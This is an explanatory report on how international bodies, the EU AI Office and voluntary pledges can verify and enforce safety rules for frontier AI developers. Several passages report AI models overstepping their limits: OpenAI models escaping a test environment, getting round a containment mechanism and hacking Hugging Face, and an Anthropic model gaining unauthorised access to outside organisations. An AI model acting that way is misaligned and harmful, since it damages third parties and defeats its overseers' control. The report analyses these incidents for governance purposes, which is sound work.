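# What international bodies need in order to bind AI developers: verification, enforcement and company participation

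## How an international body can bind a private company

States set up international organisations by agreement, usually to deal with problems that none of them can manage alone. Since about 2023, governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed many such organisations for AI. Many of the proposals concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Only a few companies or state projects train these models, and nearly all of these developers are private companies.

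*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports three main reasons researchers give for preferring international rules to national ones: the hardware supply chain crosses borders, so checking compliance takes cooperation; the harms also cross borders; and states that compete with one another may neglect safety. Many existing international initiatives nevertheless rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A binding rule, by contrast, is legally obligatory, and breaching it has a consequence.

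*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals into seven types of institution. Only two types deal directly with what a developer may do. One coordinates policy and regulation (such as the International Civil Aviation Organization), and the other enforces standards or restrictions (such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA). The other five build scientific consensus (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change), build political consensus and set norms (the G7), stabilise a field and respond to emergencies (the Financial Stability Board), run joint research (the physics laboratory CERN), or distribute benefits (the vaccine alliance Gavi). These five do not bind developers themselves, but they can support a regime that does. A share in the benefits gives states a reason to join, and one proposal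 in the review would pair a joint laboratory with a worldwide moratorium on AI systems above a set level of computing power.

### Four legal routes

Treaties normally bind states. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* provides that "Every treaty in force is binding upon the parties to it", and Article 27 bars a party from using its domestic law to justify failing to perform. Articles 34 to 38 cover states that have not joined a treaty, and the general rule is that it creates no obligations for them without their consent. A company is not a party, so some further legal step has to connect it to the treaty's rules, and there are four candidates.

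The most common way for an international body to bind a company is through national law. States agree by treaty to regulate something, and each then passes laws that its companies must obey. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for example, requires governments to regulate cigarette makers. The convention can also protect governments that act on it. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* reports that it was crucial to Uruguay's defence when Philip Morris challenged the country's tobacco controls before an arbitration tribunal. However, *The WHO Tobacco Convention*, a commentary on the same treaty, warns that passing laws does not guarantee that a state will implement them, and that states tend to do this poorly even where the legal framework is good.

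A supranational regulator removes that step. The member states of the European Union have given its institutions power to act on companies directly, and under the EU's AI Act the European Commission can fine a developer without waiting for a national authority. Like most proposals, the Act uses a threshold, a measured level above which a duty applies. Scholefield and colleagues report that its threshold for models "with systemic risk" is more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. States rarely hand over as much power as EU members have, and no body with worldwide membership has similar power over AI companies.

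A third possibility is to make compliance a condition of access to a market or a supply. The United States attaches a condition to its licences for exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) provides figures for checking that condition against the world's supply of memory, packaging and logic wafers. Robert Trager and others have proposed an international version, summarised by Maas and Villalobos, in which an International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions. Members would then raise trade barriers against uncertified jurisdictions, and against any whose supply chains include AI from them. The great attraction of access conditions is that they can reach companies in states that have not signed an agreement. But a condition on sales does little to constrain a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

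Finally, a company can sign a contract with an international body directly. WHO runs a system for sharing influenza viruses among laboratories, and a manufacturer that wants samples of viruses with pandemic potential must sign a contract with WHO. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* describes this contract as legally binding. The standard text, *SMTA 2*, commits a maker of vaccines or antivirals to at least two items from a list, one of which is donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production to WHO in real time. The contract works because manufacturers want the samples that WHO's laboratories hold. It is hard to name anything an international body could currently offer AI developers in exchange for similar commitments, and without such an offer, companies usually sign only voluntary pledges.

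These routes can combine. The EU's supranational regulator, for example, can bind American developers largely because they want to sell in Europe.

### Where the developers and the chips are

How much any of the routes can achieve depends on the host states, whose law governs a developer or the data centres it uses. There are few such states. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, 87 of them from industry alone. American institutions produced 50, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean institutions 5. OpenAI released the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so there are probably even fewer companies at the very top than these counts suggest.

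Computing power leans further towards the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates such figures from customs records, satellite images and company disclosures.) The five largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026 all stand on American soil:

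| Data centre | Location | IT power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first in early November. Estimates of this kind are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors of that size could change the order, but the largest data centers would still be in the United States.

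Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so a regulator also has to deal with the companies that do. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the US government has legal power over the owners of most AI compute as well as most of the leading developers that rent it.

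Chip manufacturing is the exception to American dominance. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, primarily in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Its share of the contract chipmaking market, which includes chips of every kind, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, took over 90% by value of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging capacity in 2025, Epoch AI found. Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing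 chain in China, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips that year.

An agreement without the United States would miss most of the leading developers and most of the computing hardware. An agreement without China would miss the only other country with a comparable output of models, and would give American developers an argument against accepting limits. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could help to cut off the supply of chips, but Taiwan has no seat in the United Nations and most treaties do not allow it to join. Smuggling also weakens control over supply. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

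### Verification, enforcement and the price of a breach

Verification is how others establish whether a party is keeping a rule. Enforcement covers what happens to a party that breaks the rule, and who makes it happen. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes one arms control treaty that lacks verification and an agency that can verify but not enforce. The treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a secret weapons programme, and until defectors exposed the programme, other states had no established breach to respond to. The agency is the IAEA, whose inspectors can visit nuclear sites and whose board can report a violation, but which cannot punish anyone. The UN Security Council decides on sanctions, and each member state then has to carry them out.

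Self-reporting is a cheaper substitute for inspection, but its record is poor. Under WHO's rules on disease outbreaks, states grade their own preparedness every year. Critics routinely question the results because states can manipulate them, according to the 2025 commentary *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, which favours combining self-reports with independent review.

Some international regimes work without inspectors. Members of the World Trade Organization exchange trade concessions, and a state whose exporters lose business can bring a claim against the state that broke its promise. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that disarmament relies on independent inspection because every state has a stake in whether any one state complies. Frontier AI looks closer to disarmament, because no foreign exporter loses business and has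 reason to complain when a developer skips a safety test.

A simple condition from the economics of crime ties verification and enforcement together. Let G be what a developer gains from a breach, p the chance of detection and S the sanction that follows detection. The breach brings in G for certain and costs S with probability p, so its expected value is G − p × S. A developer that cares only about money will comply if that value is negative, which means

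p × S > G.

Suppose that releasing a model early, without the required tests, is worth €2 billion to a developer, and that inspectors have a 40% chance of noticing. The expected penalty is then 40% of the sanction, so the sanction must exceed €5 billion to outweigh the gain. If better inspection raises the chance of detection to 80%, a sanction above €2.5 billion is enough. At 10%, the sanction must exceed €20 billion, which many companies could not pay. If the law caps the sanction at €1.5 billion, even perfect inspection would not deter the developer, which would still gain €500 million after paying.

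The calculation also assumes that detection always leads to the sanction. In the IAEA's case it may not, because governments have to agree to act. If they agree only half the time, the sanction in the original example has to exceed €10 billion to have the same effect.

The condition has serious limits for AI. States and firms do not act on calculation alone. Maas and Villalobos cite work on the effective role that even nonbinding norms may play, and other work on states that keep to the letter of a treaty while evading its purpose. A government convinced that its rival is about to gain a decisive military lead may accept any sanction. Some harms also cannot be undone by a later penalty. Nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once copies are circulating, and a fine is no remedy if humans lose control of a system. To address such harms, an international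 body needs the power to act beforehand. Scholefield and colleagues accordingly propose that a network of government AI safety institutes should have authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable.

### Six features to compare

Arrangements as different as a nuclear inspectorate and a voluntary pledge can be compared on the same features, of which six matter most.

1. The legal route to the company. It may run through national law, a supranational regulator, a condition of access or the company's own signature, and some arrangements have no route at all.
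2. Membership of the host states. For frontier AI this means the United States and China first, then the states that control the supply of chips.
3. What inspectors may see. Companies fear for their trade secrets, and so do governments on their behalf: the United States rejected a proposed verification method for biological weapons partly out of concern for proprietary information, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The usual compromise is managed access, inspection under rules that let the inspected party shield secrets unrelated to compliance.
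4. Who rules on a breach. It can be a court, a technical secretariat or a political board. Voting rules count for a lot here. In the commission that oversaw the New START nuclear treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia decided by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself.
5. What follows a breach. The consequence may be a fine, the loss of a market or a supply, sanctions by other states, or only bad publicity. It also matters whether the body can impose the consequence itself or has to ask its members.
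6. The role of the companies. They may help to write the rules, report on themselves, pay for the regulator, or open their models to independent evaluators, outside organisations that test models or check a developer's safety practices. Developers often know more about their models than any regulator does, so a body can hardly work without them, and it can easily come to depend on them.

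## The EU AI Office: fines and inspections for model developers

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It comes closer than any other international body to being a regulator of frontier developers. The Commission can question a developer, examine its models, take them off the European market and fine the company. The Act covers American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, although neither the United States nor China has agreed to these powers.

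### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules apply to models "with systemic risk", which is roughly the Act's term for frontier models. *Chapter V*, a copy of the relevant articles from the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines these as models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure capabilities before a model exists, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument.

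The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It considers the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can amend the threshold too, and will probably need to as better training methods achieve the same capabilities with less compute.

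*Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties are in addition to lighter ones for all general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

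Under Article 2, these duties apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based (AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, an unofficial copy of the original Act). Before doing so, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there to keep the model's documentation and deal with the AI Office on its behalf. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a state project could be exempt.

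### From a request for documents to a recall

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Commission's powers over models escalate. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, model reports and other evidence of compliance. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, or if the scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so.

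The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules for these evaluations. Evaluators can demand the source code, the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Unlike under managed access, the developer must give access to whatever the evaluation needs, and it is protected by a requirement that officials and experts keep what they see confidential.

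Choosing experts may prove harder than getting access. The Commission has to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and some of them have probably worked for the companies.

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can follow an evaluation by requesting that the developer comply with its obligations, mitigate a systemic risk that the evaluation has shown to be a serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities have long settled cases in a similar way.

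Finally, there are fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. (Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for failures over information and access, but Article 101 contains no such cap.)

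The Commission investigates, decides whether there was a breach and sets the fine, all without needing a political board's approval. The developer has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. It can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay matters less every month because developers replace their leading models quickly.

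A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before the enforcement powers did. It postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, and left the rules on general-purpose models largely unchanged. Its main addition for frontier developers concerns AI systems, which are products built on models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a developer builds on its own model, and gives it stronger powers over those systems than it has over the models themselves.

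| | General-purpose models | Systems built on the developer's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Technical access, including to weights and source code | Remote inspection, and entry to business premises in the EU |
| Orders | Mitigate, restrict, withdraw or recall | Corrective action, including withdrawal or recall |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for prohibited uses; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
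| Penalties for continued defiance | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day |

During a visit, officials may copy records, question staff, seal rooms and call on the police if the company obstructs them. But officials can inspect only premises in the EU, and the largest AI data centres are in the United States. Until the high-risk rules apply, the duties on systems are also fairly narrow, mostly bans on certain uses and requirements to tell people when they are dealing with AI. But the AI Office may use what it finds to enforce any part of the Act, so inspecting a chatbot could still produce evidence about the underlying model.

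### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in general terms and doesn't specify, for instance, what counts as an adequate evaluation of a frontier model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the AI Office developed with companies and other interested parties, fills in the detail in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can choose whether to sign the code.

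Most of the large Western developers signed the EU's code of practice. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company to refuse. According to the Commission's original list from August 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer was on that list.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act, so Meta has the same duties as OpenAI. But if the developer of a systemic-risk model follows neither a code nor a European standard, Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". It has to design its own method and persuade the Commission that the method is good enough. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the code can also expect more requests for information and more detailed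 questions. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code.

These burdens are small, and signing gives companies limited protection. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, and according to its preamble, codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. A signatory can follow the code and still face an investigation. The code is best understood as an easier way to comply with a binding law, which gives companies a stronger reason to join than they would have with a pledge that has no law behind it.

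### The first months of enforcement

For the first year, the AI Office relied on talks with developers. The European Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's preferred first tool, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

In July 2026, before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during cybersecurity tests and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, the Digital SME Alliance, which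 represents smaller technology companies, criticised Europe's silence. In a second set of incidents that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. More than 30 companies received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions concerned safety, while others concerned copyright and transparency and went especially to companies that had skipped the voluntary dialogues. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. He adds that the AI Office also opened channels for complaints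 and whistleblowers.

The Commission's public tone then hardened. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

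Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). These would be the first formal cases under the rules for general-purpose models, so after four months the AI Office had asked many questions but had not yet fined anyone.

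It may also lose, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents of this kind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI models escaped during a test. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin while a model is still in training. If the exclusion applies, the AI Office will have little authority over developers while they test their most capable models internally.

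### Whether the fine or the withdrawal deters

A fine deters a breach only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion can be fined at most 3% of that, or €0.9 billion. If the chance of detection is 40%, the expected fine is at most €0.36 billion, and any breach worth more than that is still profitable. Releasing a model a few weeks before a rival could easily be worth more.

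Because the cap depends on turnover, it also deters some companies less than others. At a 40% chance of detection, outweighing a gain of €2 billion takes a fine of €5 billion, which is possible only for a company with a turnover of at least about €167 billion. Alphabet is large enough, since Christoph puts 3% of its turnover at over €9 billion. But most of Alphabet's revenue comes from other businesses, and a company that only develops AI may be just as dangerous with a small fraction of the turnover. A developer with a turnover below €500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, whatever its valuation. At the same chance of detection, its expected fine is at most €6 million.

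Withdrawal from the EU market can cost a developer much more than a fine. Suppose the €30 billion developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, or €500 million a month. Less than two months off the market would cost it more than the highest fine. A year would cost €6 billion, and at a 40% chance of detection the expected loss of €2.4 billion would exceed the €2 billion gain. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, since running models for customers is expensive, but customers who switch to a rival may not come back.

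The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if the case is urgent and there is preliminary evidence of an infringement. This is the AI Office's most useful power against harms that no later penalty can undo. But the list of measures in Article 93 does not mention interim orders, so a developer could argue in court that the Commission had used an implementing regulation to give itself a new power.

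If a developer ignores a request to withdraw its model, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, with the same 3% cap. The daily penalties apply only to breaches of the rules on systems. A company with offices, customers and bank accounts in Europe is unlikely to defy the Commission openly. A developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in Europe has much less to lose, and the Commission cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

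The other difficulty is that withdrawing a model also harms Europeans. Companies and public bodies that had built services on it would suddenly lose them, and many would complain to their governments. Developers know this and will take the threat less seriously. The power to withdraw a model probably still matters more than the fine, because it can cost the developer far more and can prevent some harm rather than only penalise it. Its most plausible use is as a threat to get a developer to offer binding commitments.

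### Staff, Washington and the limits of the market

The AI Office is small for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can help. The Omnibus provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to the yearly budget negotiations. A unit of 36 can investigate two companies thoroughly but probably cannot closely monitor more than 30, so the chance of detecting violations will depend heavily on whistleblowers and on what developers report about themselves.

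Pressure from Washington could make the Commission less likely to penalise violations it detects. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. The Commission still fined X €120 million that December under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US State Department responded by barring Thierry Breton, a former commissioner associated with the law, from entering the country. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation of X under the same law, over sexually explicit images that people had made with Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). American pressure has therefore not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies, but no case has tested whether it would order a leading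 American model off the market during a trade dispute.

Developers can also keep models out of Europe. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, grants no rights to companies whose main place of business is in the EU. The European market is probably too valuable for a company that sells subscriptions and business services to abandon, but a developer could hold back a single risky model for a few months and keep selling its older ones at little cost. Europeans would then be safer from some kinds of misuse, but not from a model that escapes its developer's control or helps an attacker in another country.

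Training outside the EU is the hardest limit on enforcement to overcome. The Commission can demand remote access to a model on sale in Europe, wherever its servers are, and fine the developer for refusing. But if a developer trains a model in Texas and uses it only internally, perhaps to speed up its own research, the model may never reach the EU market, and the legal basis for applying the Act to it is weak. Developers could do some of their most dangerous work this way.

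Supporters of the Act also argue that EU rules spread beyond the EU, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. In her account, companies adopt EU rules worldwide when the EU market is large, its regulators are capable, its rules are strict, customers cannot move elsewhere, and running separate versions of a product costs more than applying the strictest rule everywhere. Other governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them.

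The last of Bradford's conditions holds for some of the Act's duties but not others. A developer trains and evaluates a frontier model once, so testing it for dangerous capabilities for the AI Office, or better protecting its weights against theft, serves customers in every country. But a company can easily delay a release in one region or switch on certain safeguards only for European users. The Act is therefore more likely to affect how developers test and secure their models than when they release them outside the EU.

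Governments could also share evaluation results. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is working on shared methods. Christoph argues that regulators elsewhere can build on the EU's work if enforcement produces useful safety information, but that the EU will have wasted its credibility if enforcement produces only paperwork.

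## Company pledges and the proposed US standards body

The European Commission can demand access to a frontier model, but no federal law in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, requires a developer to let outsiders test its models. The developers have instead signed voluntary pledges, invited some outside evaluators and published plans for a regulator of their own industry.

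### Who signed which pledge

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026, six days after AI executives appeared before the UN Security Council. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris on AI safety and security.

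| | Seoul | White House | Paris (official list of 10 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI, 01.AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
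| Governments | None | United States (President Trump) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Notable absentees | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Amazon, Microsoft, every developer outside the United States | United States, China, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI, every Chinese developer |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three. Three Chinese companies signed in Seoul, but none signed either of the later texts.

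Press reports on Paris differ from the official list in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six states and ten companies. She left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and included the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is not on the official list. She also reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, although the United States did not sign.

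### The Seoul commitments since 2024

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

No later pledge contains a promise as demanding as that one. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. It considers outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and it may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

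Compliance has been uneven. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They included the leading American developers but none of the three Chinese signatories.

Publishing a framework also does not prove that a company follows it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed account of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises. The commitments do not appoint anyone to rule on such disputes, so this one went no further than an exchange of statements.

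Part of the pledge is now law in California. Since January 2026, the state has required the largest developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). Voluntary commitments can make binding rules easier to pass, because a legislature can then require what most companies already do.

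### The White House commitment

The White House text is a single page. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of it. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways".
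2. It empowers an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. It partners with an independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. It gives an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the controls and receiving the auditors' reports.

The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended. A developer with lax controls could therefore pass if those controls worked as designed. The company also chooses its auditor, who reports to the company's board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants auditors to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

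*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that several of the companies already had many of these controls. OpenAI had a mechanism to keep its models off the open internet, but the model that hacked Hugging Face got around it. A security team also doesn't help much if managers ignore it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the hack, without success.

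The pledge specifies no consequence for a breach, and Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks argued that existing laws would punish negligent companies. His argument has some support, since OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer fraud law. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the plaintiff has to show that the company broke the law, not just the pledge.

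According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and the administration is considering whether to turn the commitment into law or regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

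### The Paris declaration

The Paris declaration is longer and covers governments as well as companies. Its most useful promise is that developers will implement mechanisms to restrict, pause or shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". The EU's AI Act binds developers least at those stages. But the signatories did not agree on when a developer must use these mechanisms, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak.

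Other promises come with so many qualifications that it would be difficult to break them:

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Developers will support it | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Safety standards | Strict compliance | Only standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" |
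| Evaluation results | Publication in a standard format | Only "non-sensitive findings" |
| Serious incidents | Stronger sharing of information | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The clause on standards could become much stronger without any change to its text. If a signatory's national authority sets strict rules, the company has already promised to comply with them. American authorities have so far set few such rules for frontier models, so the clause adds little for OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States.

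Governments also promised to offer confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This may help verification more than the clause on evaluators, since employees see things that visiting testers would not think to ask about. As with the other two pledges, a signatory that breaks this one faces no penalty beyond bad publicity.

The declaration refers to two existing arrangements that could help carry it out. Under the G7's Hiroshima process, developers can voluntarily answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers but does not inspect the companies. The other arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It has no authority over developers, and China is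 not a member.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have done more than their pledges require. Gadinis reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets round a model's safeguards on any subject) and published the result. In the spring of 2026, METR spent a month with unreleased models at four developers. But until the autumn, outside access generally covered one release at a time and was granted at the company's discretion under a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

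Anthropic changed this in October 2026 by giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares these staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. These terms give OpenAI somewhat more control than Anthropic has over METR, because an evaluator that finds something worrying outside its scope may not be able to pursue it.

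Evaluators who are there all the time have a better chance of detecting a problem while a model is in training or in use only inside the company. They are comparable to bank examiners in what they see, but they lack the same powers. A bank cannot send its examiner away, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in by choice, and no law stops them from ending the arrangement, which would leave an evaluator able to do little except announce that it had lost access.

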